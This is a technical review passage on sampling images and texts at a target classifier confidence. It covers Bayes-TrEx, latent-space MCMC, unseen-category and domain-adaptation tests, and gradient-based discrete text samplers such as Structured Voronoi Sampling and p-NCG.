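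A prompted model needs no fine-tuning on a fixed list of categories. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) compared a fine-tuned RoBERTa with Claude Haiku, which received only instructions, on requests to a conversational assistant. On a narrow domain with plenty of labelled data, Haiku was significantly worse and far more expensive. The paper recommends prompting where the list of categories keeps changing or where many requests fall outside the list.

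## Bayes-TrEx: sampling images at a chosen confidence

Lee and colleagues, and Sricharan and Srivastava, generated training outliers that a classifier labels with either very low or very high confidence. Someone inspecting a trained classifier may want realistic images at a particular confidence, such as one that it labels "ankle boot" with 99% confidence, or one for which it splits its confidence evenly between the digits 1 and 7. *BAYES-TREX* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduces a way to sample such images without changing the classifier.

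Bayes-TrEx takes a classifier $f$ that turns an input $x$ into K probabilities, a target $p^*$ for those probabilities, and a distribution $p(x)$ of realistic inputs. The aim is to sample from $p(x \mid f(x) = p^*)$, the distribution of realistic inputs on which the classifier's output equals the target.

Without $p(x)$, the task would be easier but less informative. Booth and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes corgis from loaves of bread. An optimizer could adjust the pixels of any picture until each category gets 50%, but the resulting image would almost never occur. With $p(x)$ included, the method favours plausible pictures that lie between the two categories.

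### A tolerance around the target

Inputs whose confidence exactly equals the target take up almost no space. If inputs had only two dimensions, those with a confidence of exactly 0.7 would typically form a curve, which has no area. This makes them hard to sample with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which makes many small random changes to an input and accepts or rejects each one depending on how probable the input is before and after the change. Off the curve, the probability and its gradient are both zero, so the sampler has nothing to guide it towards the curve and could only reach it by chance.

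Booth and colleagues therefore allow near misses and give them less weight the further they are from the target. When the target concerns a single category $k$, the sampler draws from

$$p(x \mid u = p^*) \;\propto\; p(x)\, \exp\left(-\frac{(p^* - f_k(x))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the classifier's probability for category $k$, and $u$ is that probability with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added. $\sigma$ acts as the tolerance. A smaller value brings the samples closer to the target but makes them harder to find. With a very large $\sigma$, the method would return ordinary samples from $p(x)$.

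Booth and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.05 in all their experiments. With a target confidence of 1, an input at confidence 0.9 has a weight of exp(−2), or about 0.14, relative to an equally realistic input at confidence 1. At confidence 0.5 the weight is exp(−50), or about 2 in 10²², so such an input will practically never appear among the final samples.

The tiny weights still guide the sampler because it compares them. Moving from confidence 0.49 to 0.50 raises the weight from exp(−52) to exp(−50), a factor of about 7.5. If the two inputs are equally realistic, a simple random-walk sampler always accepts this move and accepts the reverse move only about 13% of the time. It can therefore move towards the target from far away, as long as the confidence changes a little with each step.

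Because the weight multiplies $p(x)$, common inputs that miss the target can outnumber rare ones that hit it among the samples. Booth and colleagues generated images between the digits 8 and 9 for eleven pairs of target confidences. When the target was 0.5 for each digit, the classifier's confidence averaged 0.48 for each. When the target was 0.1 for an 8 and 0.9 for a 9, the averages were 0.03 and 0.94. For this target, an input that the classifier is certain is a 9 has a weight of only exp(−4), about 0.02. But such inputs are probably so much more common than inputs that hit the target that they still move the average towards certainty.

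An earlier version of the method used a different tolerance. Booth, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks*, used a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to one:

$$\tilde{p} \sim \text{Dir}(\alpha f(x))$$

The weight of an input is the density of $\tilde{p}$ at the target, and a larger $\alpha$ makes the tolerance stricter. Bayes-TrEx uses $\alpha = 10$ in a two-category test, which is fairly lenient. If the target is 0.5 for each category, an input with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has 40% of the weight of an input that matches the target exactly. Under the Gaussian version with $\sigma = 0.05$ applied to both probabilities, it has about one ten-millionth of the weight of an exact match.

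The earlier version was less accurate on handwritten digits than the 2021 version. One target was 0.46 each for 1 and 7 and 0.01 for every other digit. The samples missed it by an average of 6.2 or 7.9 percentage points per category, depending on the image generator. For comparison, a classifier that was certain of a 1 would miss by only 10.8 points, because it would still be nearly right on the eight digits other than 1 and 7. In the 2021 version, samples for an even split between 1 and 7 averaged 0.49 for each, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.03.

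### Searching a generator's latent space

The images of digits and clothing have 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, and almost every combination of those numbers looks like noise. Booth and colleagues avoid this space by searching the inputs of an image generator instead. A generator $g$ turns a short list of numbers $z$, the latent vector, into an image $x = g(z)$. The sampler changes $z$, produces the image, passes it to the classifier and weighs the result:

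$$p(z \mid u = p^*) \;\propto\; p(z)\, \exp\left(-\frac{(p^* - f_k(g(z)))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

For digits and clothing, $z$ has just five numbers, and $p(z)$ is a standard Gaussian distribution. Any reasonably probable $z$ should give an image like the generator's training images.

Bayes-TrEx generated these images with either a GAN or a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress images into short vectors and reconstruct them, usually with some blur. On a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better, the GAN scored 11.8 on digits and the VAE scored 72.3.

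The third dataset, CLEVR, consists of computer-rendered scenes of cubes, cylinders and spheres, so it needs no learned generator. For CLEVR, $z$ describes the scene, including the position and colour of each object, and rendering software turns $z$ into an image.

The choice of sampler depends on whether gradients are available. For images of digits and clothing, Bayes-TrEx can compute the gradient of the confidence with respect to $z$ through the classifier and the generator, so it can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This sampler treats $z$ as a particle on a landscape whose valleys are the probable regions. It gives the particle a random push, follows its path for many steps, and accepts or rejects its final position. A single proposal can therefore move $z$ a long way.

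CLEVR's rendering software provides no gradients, so Booth and colleagues used random-walk Metropolis. This simpler sampler moves an object slightly or changes its colour, then renders the new scene. It accepts the change if the weight rises, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new weight to the old.

No general test shows when an MCMC run has gone on long enough. Booth and colleagues chose their stopping points by how much computation they required and how well the results seemed to match the targets. They stopped after 2,000 samples for digits and clothing and after 500 for CLEVR, where each step took 3.75 seconds and a run took about half an hour on one graphics card.

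### Unseen digits, clothing and cones

To study unseen categories, Booth and colleagues trained the classifier on five of the ten digits or types of clothing and a GAN on only the other five, so every generated image came from categories absent from the classifier's training data. For each of the classifier's own categories, they then used the sampler to search for images that the classifier would assign to that category with confidence 1. For CLEVR, they used an existing classifier, removed the target shape from the scenes and added cones, which had not been in the classifier's training data.

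| Data | Known to the classifier | Available to the generator | Example of a target | Average confidence reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0, 1, 3, 6, 9 | 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 | "6" | 1.00 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Pullover, dress, sandal, shirt, ankle boot | T-shirt, trousers, coat, sneaker, bag | "Sandal" | 1.00 |
| Rendered scenes (CLEVR) | Cubes, cylinders, spheres | Cones and the two non-target shapes | "One cylinder" | 0.96 |

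For all ten targets in the digit and clothing tests, the sampler found images that the classifier labelled with near certainty, although a classifier with five categories could have had a top confidence as low as 0.2 on these images. The appendix reports confidences from 0.976 to 0.995, including 0.989 for the digit 6, which is slightly below the rounded figure in the main table. For CLEVR, they range from 0.92 for "five cubes", which needed 1,500 samples instead of 500, to 0.98 for "one cube".

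Some of the mistakes are easy to understand, such as the clothing classifier labelling unseen sneakers as other footwear, either sandals or ankle boots. But it also labelled various bags as sandals, shirts and ankle boots. Booth and colleagues found few sensible confusions among the digits, which they attributed to how different the digits look. In CLEVR, the classifier mistook cones for each of the three known shapes. For the cube target, they confirmed the cause with a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect the classifier's answer.

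An unfamiliar object may have little effect on a classifier if the familiar ones are still in the image. In the 2020 paper, Booth and colleagues trained a classifier on drawings of a triangle above a rectangle, which formed either a squat house or a slender rocket, and then tested it with a circle drawn over them. Average confidence fell by 1.6% on rockets and rose by 1.1% on houses, and accuracy didn't change on either. These drawings still had a correct answer, whereas the CLEVR test removed the target shape.

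These tests judge an answer wrong based on the generator's training data, without a person checking each image. A GAN trained on 4s and 7s could blend them into something most people would read as a 9, and the classifier's answer of "9" would then be reasonable. This concern applies much less to a bag labelled as a shirt. One of the published CLEVR examples happens to contain no cone, so the error there must come from the familiar shapes.

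Booth and colleagues stress that the test set had not revealed the confusion of bags with ankle boots. They cite a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier mistakes each category for each other one, which shows no bags labelled as ankle boots. But the matrix appears to come from a classifier trained on all ten types of clothing, which weakens the comparison. That classifier can label a bag correctly, while the five-category one has to give it another label. A fairer comparison would run the five-category classifier on the test set's real bags and count how many it labelled as ankle boots, and with what confidence.

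The advantage over a test set is better supported for known categories. The classifier gave only 12 of the 10,000 test digits between 40% and 60% confidence for each of two categories, and those 12 covered 10 of the 45 possible pairs. With images from a VAE, the sampler covered 38 pairs. The test set also contained 84 digits that the classifier appeared to get wrong with at least 85% confidence. Booth and colleagues relabelled these by hand and found that 60 had been mislabelled, leaving 24 real errors.

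### Accuracy at high confidence after domain adaptation

Booth and colleagues also used the sampler to compare confidence with accuracy when the style of the images changes but the categories don't. They trained a baseline classifier on labelled photographs of house numbers, and it was 61% accurate on handwritten digits. A second classifier, which also learned from unlabelled handwritten digits, was 71% accurate. It was trained with adversarial discriminative domain adaptation (ADDA), a technique that makes a network's internal representations of two kinds of image more alike.

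Booth and colleagues then generated images of handwritten digits that each classifier would label with confidence near 100%, and labelled ten images for each predicted digit by hand. The baseline was right on 80% of its images and ADDA on 72%. Every image in the group that ADDA confidently called a 1 was a 0. They conclude that adaptation made the classifier more accurate overall but also more overconfident.

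The direction of that conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With 100 images per classifier, a gap of 8 percentage points is only about 1.3 times its standard error, even if the images are independent, and they may not be, because successive MCMC samples tend to resemble each other. The figures are stronger evidence that both classifiers are overconfident, because even an accuracy of 80% is far too low at a confidence of about 99%.

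ADDA's accuracy on these images is also almost the same as its overall accuracy, 72% against 71%, while the baseline's rose from 61% to 80%. That would mean ADDA's high confidence says hardly anything about whether it is right. (The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because one comes from generated images spread evenly over the ten answers and the other from the real test set.)

### Existence and frequency of confident errors

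In the domain-adaptation test, some confident answers were right and others wrong, so counting the errors was informative. On unseen categories, every answer is wrong by construction, and the sampler selects only for confident ones. The samples it finds therefore show that confident errors exist, but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

Suppose one classifier has at least 95% confidence on half of all the bags a generator can produce, and another has it on only one in 10,000. The sampler could return a similar set of bags labelled "ankle boot" for both. The difference matters for ECE, which depends on average confidence over all unseen inputs. Drawing a few thousand bags from the generator at random, with no target confidence, would give an estimate of that average. Targeted sampling is most useful when errors are so rare that random draws would miss them.

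For continuous inputs such as images, the existence of some input at a given confidence is almost guaranteed. Alavi, Shojaeinasab and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities*, set out the argument for machine vibrations. Take one signal with a fault probability below the target and another with a probability above it, and change the first gradually into the second. If the classifier's output varies continuously along the way, it must pass through the target at some point. As they note, the signal at that point need not be realistic, and an algorithm need not find it. (The argument also needs a continuous path between inputs, which text doesn't offer.)

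*Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) directly estimates how often each output score occurs among all possible images of a given size. Its sampler keeps a running count of the scores it has visited and favours images whose scores it has visited less often. The corrections needed to even out the visits give an estimate of how many images have each score. For images of 5 × 5 black or white pixels, of which there are about 34 million, the estimate closely matched an exhaustive count.

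They then applied it to a small network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s with 97.8% accuracy. A strongly positive or negative score means the network is nearly certain of one of the two digits. Real test digits scored between −20 and 12, while most possible images scored around −55. By this estimate, the network is almost certain about nearly every possible 28 × 28 image. Liu and colleagues found no recognizable digits among hundreds of sampled images, including some with scores in the range of real digits.

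These are frequencies among all arrangements of pixels, and nearly all of these arrangements are noise that no camera or scanner would produce. Bayes-TrEx searches realistic images but doesn't count them. Liu and colleagues don't prove that their combined sampler converges, and on a larger network it had not finished converging. *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data* (2023) builds on this kind of sampling to estimate a model's precision and recall over an input space, with people annotating the sampled inputs. It notes that inputs typical of one model's output can be untypical of another's, so the same samples are hard to reuse for comparing models.

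The generator also limits what Bayes-TrEx can find. A GAN trained on T-shirts, trousers, coats, sneakers and bags will not produce a hat, even if the classifier would confidently mislabel one. The tester must already have images of the unseen categories or be able to draw them, as with the cones, so the method cannot uncover problems with a category that nobody has thought of. GANs may also fail to reproduce the full variety of their training images. Booth and colleagues restrict the method to low-dimensional latent spaces because MCMC in high-dimensional ones is still an open problem.

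The sampler failed to reach several targets. With the VAE, it found no images that split the classifier's confidence evenly for 7 of the 45 pairs of digits, including 0 and 7, or for 17 of the 45 pairs of clothing types. It also found no ambiguous CLEVR scenes. When the generator had learned every type of clothing except trousers, the sampler could not find an image that the classifier labeled as trousers with high confidence. For CLEVR scenes without cylinders, the target confidence in "two cylinders" was 1, but the sampled images averaged only 0.55.

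When the sampler fails to find an image at the chosen confidence, the generator may be unable to produce one, or the sampler may have missed it. Booth and colleagues tried to tell which was the case for a GAN that generates digits, where the sampler rarely found images that the classifier split evenly between two digits. They trained a new classifier to divide its probability equally between the correct digit and the next one, so that every 0 should get 50% for 0 and 50% for 1. With the same GAN, the sampler succeeded on all ten pairs. They conclude that the original classifier rarely gives ambiguous predictions on sharp, realistic images.

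The experiment shows that the sampler can work with a GAN, but its task is easier than the original one. Under the new classifier, all ordinary images of a 0 are hits, and they make up roughly a tenth of the GAN's output. Under the original classifier, the ambiguous images might form a very thin strip between two digits, which the sampler could still miss. The conclusion is probably right, because the test set contains so few ambiguous digits, but a failed search alone is weak evidence that a confidence level never occurs.

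### Later methods for images and signals

MCMC has to start a new search for every target, but a generator can learn to take the target as an input. *DISSECT* (2021) describes Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, in which a GAN receives an image and a desired classifier output and edits the image to match. Its training loss includes the KL divergence between the desired output and the classifier's output. Lee and colleagues used the same kind of penalty with the uniform distribution as the only target. Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration lets the user vary the target, but it finds only one way of changing each image.

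*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) uses a style-based GAN, whose latent space separates broad attributes of an image from random detail. It searches for images to which the classifier gives nearly equal probabilities for the original category and another one. The tester chooses the categories, but the target is always an even split.

Diffusion models offer a way around the small latent spaces. They generate an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, steer this process with a classifier. At each step they shift the partly formed image in the direction that brings the classifier's output closer to a target:

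$$x_{t-1} = \text{denoise}(x_t) - \gamma\, \nabla_{x_t}\, \ell\bigl(f(x_t), y\bigr)$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the steering strength, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy between the target $y$ and the classifier's output. For an image between a 3 and a 7, the target is 0.5 for each. The diffusion model keeps the image looking like a handwritten digit, as $p(x)$ does in Bayes-TrEx. The loss would also allow an uneven target such as 0.8 and 0.2, although the experiments aimed for even splits.

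Steering does not guarantee a suitable image, and unlike MCMC, it has no rule for rejecting bad steps. Wei and colleagues filter the images afterwards, keeping one only if its two highest probabilities are both above 0.4 and a second model, trained on people's judgments, scores it above 0.5 for looking like a digit.

Bayes-TrEx also adjusts a single image so that one classifier labels it a 3 and another labels it a 7, and keeps the image if both are more than 90% confident. At least one classifier must then be confidently wrong, and no one has to label the image to know this.

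Wei and colleagues went further than Booth and colleagues in checking the images with human viewers. After excluding inattentive participants, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people on almost 20,000 images. They counted an image as a success if at least 80% of the answers named one of the two intended digits and each of the two got at least 10%. The success rate was above 35% for easily confused pairs such as 1 and 7 or 4 and 9, and below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. People largely agreed on about half the images.

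For one of the classifiers, the correlation between its uncertainty and the viewers' was only 0.08. It rose to 0.74 after the classifier was fine-tuned on people's answers. An image chosen because an ordinary classifier gives two classes equal probability may therefore still be clear to a person.

Alavi and colleagues compare the two main strategies, a trained generator and a separate search for each input, on vibration signals from machine bearings. A group of classifiers estimates the probability that a bearing is faulty, and both methods try to produce signals for which that estimate is 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. The generator, a GAN, learns to edit a real signal to reach the target. The search adjusts one signal at a time by following the gradient, with a penalty for moving far from the original.

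The GAN missed the target by 0.046 to 0.059 on average, and between 50% and 68% of its signals fell within the tolerance. Direct optimization missed by 0.005 to 0.008, and every signal it retained was within the tolerance. It also changed the signals less on average, although the GAN's reported running time was shorter in most settings. At least on these signals, a separate search hit a chosen confidence far more reliably than a generator trained in advance.

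Alavi and colleagues did not measure their classifiers' calibration. They warn that an output of 0.5 for a generated signal means the classifier is uncertain about it, not that the signal has a 50% chance of coming from a faulty bearing. Neither they nor Wei and colleagues tested unseen categories. Their methods could in principle replace the sampler in the test with bags and ankle boots, if someone trained the diffusion model on the unseen categories or started the optimization from real examples of them.

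## Sampling text when words are discrete

Extending Bayes-TrEx from images to text would require a source of realistic texts and a way to search it. A language model can serve as the source because it assigns a probability to any string of words, but the search is harder.

Researchers have mostly studied this search for another purpose, controlled generation, in which a language model has to write a text with a given property, such as a description of a Japanese restaurant. The usual approach gives each text $w$ an energy $U(w)$ and tries to draw texts with probability

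$$\pi(w) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{-U(w)}, \qquad U(w) = -\log p_{\text{LM}}(w) - \beta \log p_{\text{cls}}(t \mid w)$$

Here $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the language model's probability for the text, $p_{\text{cls}}(t \mid w)$ is a classifier's probability that the text has property $t$, $\beta$ sets the weight of the classifier, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Texts with lower energy are more likely, so the last term pushes the classifier's probability towards 1. One could instead target a chosen confidence $p^*$ by replacing that term with the squared penalty from Bayes-TrEx, $(p^* - f_k(w))^2 / 2\sigma^2$. The main experiments on text samplers use only the version that pushes towards 1, so they are indirect evidence about targets such as 0.5.

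$Z$ is infeasible to compute because GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows some 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. MCMC avoids computing $Z$ because it only compares the current text with a proposed one, but it needs proposals that are likely to be accepted. Putting a random word in a random place nearly always produces nonsense, so Du, Amini and colleagues expect a simple random-walk sampler to reject almost every proposal (*Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, 2024). They also rule out exact Gibbs sampling, which redraws one token at a time given all the others, because each redraw would require scoring the text with every token in the vocabulary.

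### The smallest change to a text

The smallest change to a text of fixed length replaces a whole token, whereas a pixel can become slightly brighter. In an invented example, a bank's classifier estimates the probability that a customer wants to close an account, and the target is 0.5. The weights come from the squared penalty.

| Message | Classifier's probability | Weight with σ = 0.05 | Weight with σ = 0.2 |
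|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to cancel my card" | 0.95 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.08 |
| "I want to replace my card" | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| "I want to activate my card" | 0.10 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.14 |

Suppose the language model gives all three messages the same probability. With σ = 0.05, a simple sampler that reaches "replace" will almost always stay there, because it would accept a move to "activate" about once in 10¹³ attempts and a move to "cancel" even more rarely. This is a problem if another message scores closer to the target of 0.5 than "replace", which scores 0.60. A message at exactly 0.5 might be two word changes away, but if the message in between scores 0.95 or 0.10, the sampler will almost never reach it by that route.

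With σ = 0.2, the sampler accepts the move to "activate" 15% of the time and the move to "cancel" 9% of the time. It can now move between messages, but about a fifth of its samples are one of these two, both far from the target. The average over all samples is 0.56, which looks acceptable, so the misses can't be seen from the average alone.

Booth and colleagues mention the option of starting with a large σ and gradually reducing it. This would help a text sampler move around early on, but the sampler still couldn't find a word that scores 0.5 if none exists.

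### Gradients and word swaps

Inside a language model, each token becomes an embedding, and the energy has a gradient with respect to that vector. If $x$ stands for the current embeddings and $x'$ for those after a swap, the gradient gives an estimate of the change in energy:

$$U(x') - U(x) \approx \nabla U(x)^\top (x' - x)$$

This method is fast because one gradient calculation gives an estimate for every possible swap at every position. But the estimate is reliable only for small movements, and swapping in another word may require a large one. Du and colleagues report that using the estimate across the whole vocabulary led to an acceptance rate near zero.

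An artificial example shows how badly the gradient-based estimate can fail. Suppose a vocabulary has two words, with embeddings −1 and +1, and the energy is $U(x) = c(3x - x^3)/4$. The gradient is zero at both words for any $c$, so the estimated change in energy from swapping them is zero. The true difference is $c$. With $c = 3$, one word is about 20 times as probable as the other.

The gradient method also needs the classifier and the language model to share embeddings. Amini, Du and Cotterell (2023) met this requirement in *Structured Voronoi Sampling* by training a classifier on top of GPT-2's representations. A tester can't do that with an existing BERT classifier, which also splits text into different tokens from GPT-2. This problem doesn't arise with images, because classifiers and generators can both work with pixels.

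### Moving through the space between words

Two samplers from 2022 let the vectors move freely between words. COLD, by Qin and colleagues, treats the energy as a function of any vector, whether or not it belongs to a word. MuCoLa, by Kumar and colleagues, takes a gradient step with added noise (known as a Langevin step) and then rounds each vector to the nearest word:

$$x' = \text{Proj}\left(x - \frac{\alpha}{2} \nabla U(x) + \sqrt{\alpha}\, \xi\right)$$

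Here $\xi$ is Gaussian noise, $\alpha$ is the step size and Proj rounds each vector to the nearest word. When the aim is to sample text at a chosen confidence, rounding can undo the step. The moved vectors may give a confidence of exactly 0.5 while the nearest words give 0.95. Kong and colleagues avoided this problem because they used their perturbed embeddings only for training.

Du and colleagues argue that neither COLD nor MuCoLa samples from its intended distribution. COLD samples from a distribution over all vectors, which may bear little relation to the distribution over actual texts, even though the same formula defines the energies in both. If the energy does not rise fast enough far from the words, the sampler can drift to infinity. MuCoLa returns to real words, but it only uses gradients at those words, and the two-word case shows that these gradients don't determine how probable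 the words are.

The test used a toy language with two words and texts of five words, small enough to compute the exact distribution. COLD's distribution was far from the exact one. MuCoLa's came fairly close for some step sizes but never matched it. With GPT-2, the average energy of MuCoLa's samples fell at first, then settled at a different value from that of ordinary samples.

The standard repair for a biased sampler is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which computes a ratio for each proposal:

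$$R = \frac{\pi(x')}{\pi(x)} \times \frac{q(x \mid x')}{q(x' \mid x)}$$

Here $q(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$. The sampler accepts the proposal if $R$ is at least 1, and otherwise accepts it with probability $R$. The second fraction corrects for moves that are more likely to be proposed in one direction than in the other. For MuCoLa, computing $q$ means finding the probability that a noisy vector lands closer to one word than to any other. This is an integral over an irregular region with about a thousand dimensions, and the approximation methods that Du and colleagues tried barely worked beyond a hundred dimensions.

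### Structured Voronoi Sampling

Amini and colleagues divide the embedding space into Voronoi cells, one for each word. A word's cell contains all points closer to its embedding than to any other word's. They spread each word's probability over its cell, so drawing a point and taking the nearest word gives each word with the right probability. For a text of 20 tokens, each token has its own point, and the sampler moves all 20 points at once.

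Within a cell, the language model's gradient determines the shape of the density. At the border between two cells, the density jumps because the neighbouring word may be far more or less probable. Ordinary Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves a particle in small steps that assume the density is smooth, so a jump produces large errors and many rejections.

Structured Voronoi Sampling uses a method from mechanics, giving the particle a random momentum and moving it until it meets a border. Let $r_\perp$ be the part of the momentum at right angles to the border, and $\Delta U$ the rise in potential energy on the other side. If $r_\perp^2 > 2\Delta U$, the particle crosses and $r_\perp$ falls to $\sqrt{r_\perp^2 - 2\Delta U}$. Otherwise, it bounces back with $r_\perp$ reversed. Either way, the sum of potential and kinetic energy stays the same. After the step, the sampler accepts or rejects the new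 position and finds the nearest words.

For example, suppose a particle with $r_\perp = 2$ reaches the cell of a word half as probable as the current one. The energy rises by ln 2, or about 0.69, so the particle crosses and continues with $r_\perp$ reduced to 1.62. If the new word were a tenth as probable, the energy would have to rise by 2.3, and the particle would bounce.

The example assumes that both cells have the same volume under the method's Gaussian. Otherwise $\Delta U$ needs a correction for the difference, which brings back the same impossible integral. Amini and colleagues assume equal volumes for text and acknowledge that this may be false. Du and colleagues, who include Amini and both coauthors of the earlier paper, call the assumption unrealistic for real language models.

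Without the correction, words with big cells turn up too often, and the error could be large because it multiplies over positions. If the cells in one 20-token text were each twice as large as those in another, the first text would appear about a million times too often relative to the second. Amini and colleagues also say that their text experiments followed earlier work in using uncorrected Langevin dynamics, which omits the final accept-or-reject step, so the proof that the sampler is correct does not cover its use on text.

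### Proposing only real words

Du and colleagues avoid the space between words altogether. Their first sampler, p-NCG, scores each real word as a candidate and draws from

$$q(x' \mid x) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2} \nabla U(x)^\top (x' - x) - \frac{1}{2\alpha} \|x' - x\|_p^p\right)$$

The first term uses the gradient to favour swaps that should lower the energy. The second penalizes words far from the current word in embedding space, where the gradient is unreliable. Because $q$ is now a list of probabilities over a finite vocabulary, the sampler can compute it exactly and apply the Metropolis–Hastings rule. That rule uses the true energy of the proposed text, so a poor gradient estimate slows the sampler but doesn't bias the result.

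The formula treats the positions separately, so p-NCG can propose new words at all of them at once. This works well from a random start. But once a sentence has taken shape, p-NCG proposes at most one change per step, and in roughly 15% of steps it proposes none. Du and colleagues then switch to a second sampler, Gibbs with Langevin (GwL), which picks one position and always proposes a different word there.

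For a simple family of distributions, Du and colleagues prove that the error of p-NCG without the accept-or-reject rule shrinks to zero as the step size $\alpha$ does. But they also prove that the number of steps needed grows at least in proportion to $e^{c/2\alpha}$, where $c$ depends on the distance between the two closest points the sampler can occupy. Halving $\alpha$ squares this factor. A smaller step size would give smaller moves in a continuous space, but a sampler moving between words hardly ever moves at all, because the nearest other word is as far away as before.

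### Control, fluency and diversity

Both papers fine-tuned GPT-2 on short restaurant descriptions and generated 20 texts of 20 tokens for each of seven types of food. (Amini and colleagues give the total as 120, but seven times 20 is 140.) A separate classifier judged whether each text matched the requested food. Perplexity measures fluency, and lower is better. A value of 5 means that each token was about as hard for the language model to predict as a choice among five equally likely tokens. The last two columns measure diversity by the share of distinct single words and three-word sequences.

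| Method | Success | Perplexity | Distinct words | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without control | 0.12 | 5.10 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| FUDGE | 0.30 | 5.59 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| MuCoLa | 0.58 | 33.09 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Voronoi density, Langevin steps | 0.91 | 14.26 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Structured Voronoi Sampling | 0.92 | 13.9 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| p-NCG | 0.96 | 6.82 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
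| p-NCG, then GwL | 0.99 | 5.17 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

FUDGE generates text from left to right, using a classifier's prediction about the finished text to adjust the choice of each word. The text is fluent but usually doesn't match the requested food.

Amini and colleagues' results for each food type show that MuCoLa's overall perplexity is misleading. Its perplexity was 88 for French food and 83 for Japanese food, but it averaged 12 on the other five types, slightly better than Structured Voronoi Sampling on the same five. MuCoLa's more consistent weakness was control, with a success rate of 0.52 on those five types compared with 0.92 for Structured Voronoi Sampling.

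The crossing and bouncing at cell borders seems to have contributed little. Plain Langevin steps on the same Voronoi density did about as well and took 31 seconds per batch instead of 84. In a second test, where the goal was text with positive sentiment, the two methods had success rates of 0.82 and 0.84, and the simpler one produced more fluent text.

Du and colleagues credit their better results to drawing from the right distribution. The combined sampler's perplexity supports this explanation, since it almost equals that of ordinary GPT-2 text. But the table compares whole systems with different settings. The classifier's weight $\beta$ was 2.0 for MuCoLa, 1.5 for the two Voronoi methods and 1.25 for the new samplers, so the methods had different target distributions. The difference in success for p-NCG alone, 0.96 against 0.92, could also be due to chance with 140 texts. The gain in fluency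 is much larger, but it was measured with the same language model whose probability the samplers were already using.

### Length, common phrasing and the true category

These experiments fixed the length at 20 tokens, and some of the published texts stop mid-sentence, such as one that ends "fast food restaurant that is in". A classifier's confidence may change once the sentence is complete. Varying the length is awkward for gradient methods because the gradient covers only the 20 existing embeddings and doesn't estimate the effect of inserting another. A sampler could propose insertions and deletions and adjust its acceptance rule for them, but it would need another way to find good proposals.

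If length could vary, comparing texts by probability would also favour short ones. At a perplexity of 5.1, each extra token divides a text's probability by about five, so a typical 20-token text is about 12 million times as probable as a 30-token one. A correct sampler still returns long texts because there are so many more of them. A sampler that hasn't run for long enough, or that only looks for the most probable text at the target, will drift towards short, common phrasing. Amini and colleagues warn that text with high probability under a language model can be repetitive or dull. In their restaurant test, every MCMC method used a narrower range of words than uncontrolled GPT-2, although this may be partly because the methods had to write about the requested food.

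A strict target can make the sampled text worse, because the penalty for missing the target can outweigh the language model's probabilities. A 20-token text with a perplexity of 5.1 is about $e^{37}$ times as probable as one with a perplexity of 33. In the bank example, a tolerance of σ = 0.05 penalizes a message at 0.95 by a factor of $e^{40.5}$, so a garbled message exactly at the target would score higher than a fluent one at 0.95. With σ = 0.2, the penalty is only about $e^{2.5}$, and the fluent message scores much higher.

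For unseen categories, the sampler must also avoid changing the text's true category. Suppose a classifier was trained on football reports but not chess reports, and the target is a confidence near 1 in "football". A sampler that starts from a report on a chess match can reach the target by replacing the chess words with football words. The classifier is then correct, so the test doesn't measure how it handles chess. Bayes-TrEx reduced this risk by using a GAN trained only on the unseen categories. A language model fine-tuned only on chess reports would help in the same way, but it would still give every string some probability, so a strict target could push the sampler to a football report.

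Someone therefore has to check the category of each sample. The restaurant tests used a classifier with an $F_1$ of 0.90 for this, which is a weak basis for distinguishing success rates of 0.96 and 0.99. An automatic judge is even less suitable for unseen categories, because the test is meant to measure the same ability the judge would need, which is recognizing text that belongs to none of the known categories.

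### Samplers since 2025

*Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) also draws on gradient-based sampling over discrete words. It claims to be the first paper to explicitly link such sampling with controlled generation, although Du and colleagues had already used it for that purpose. It cites earlier work in which the sampler searches for a bias, an adjustment that steers a language model as it writes from left to right. That approach reached satisfactory texts faster than changing all the words directly. It is appealing here because the language model repairs the rest of the sentence after each change.

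Another option is a diffusion language model, which builds a text by removing noise over many steps, much as image diffusion models do. Continuous versions add the noise to embeddings, so they eventually have to turn vectors back into words. Discrete versions typically start from blanks and fill them in, so they don't need that step. *GRAFT* (2026) concerns sampling from continuous models, and *Grab a Coffee* (2026) concerns guidance for discrete ones.

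In principle, a classifier could steer such a model towards a chosen confidence, as Wei and colleagues did with images of digits. The classifier would have to either judge texts that are still half blank or predict the finished texts. FUDGE has a similar problem with unfinished sentences, and its success rate of 0.30 suggests that such predictions can be poor. As with the digits, a tester would also have to filter the finished texts.

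### The comparison with rendered scenes

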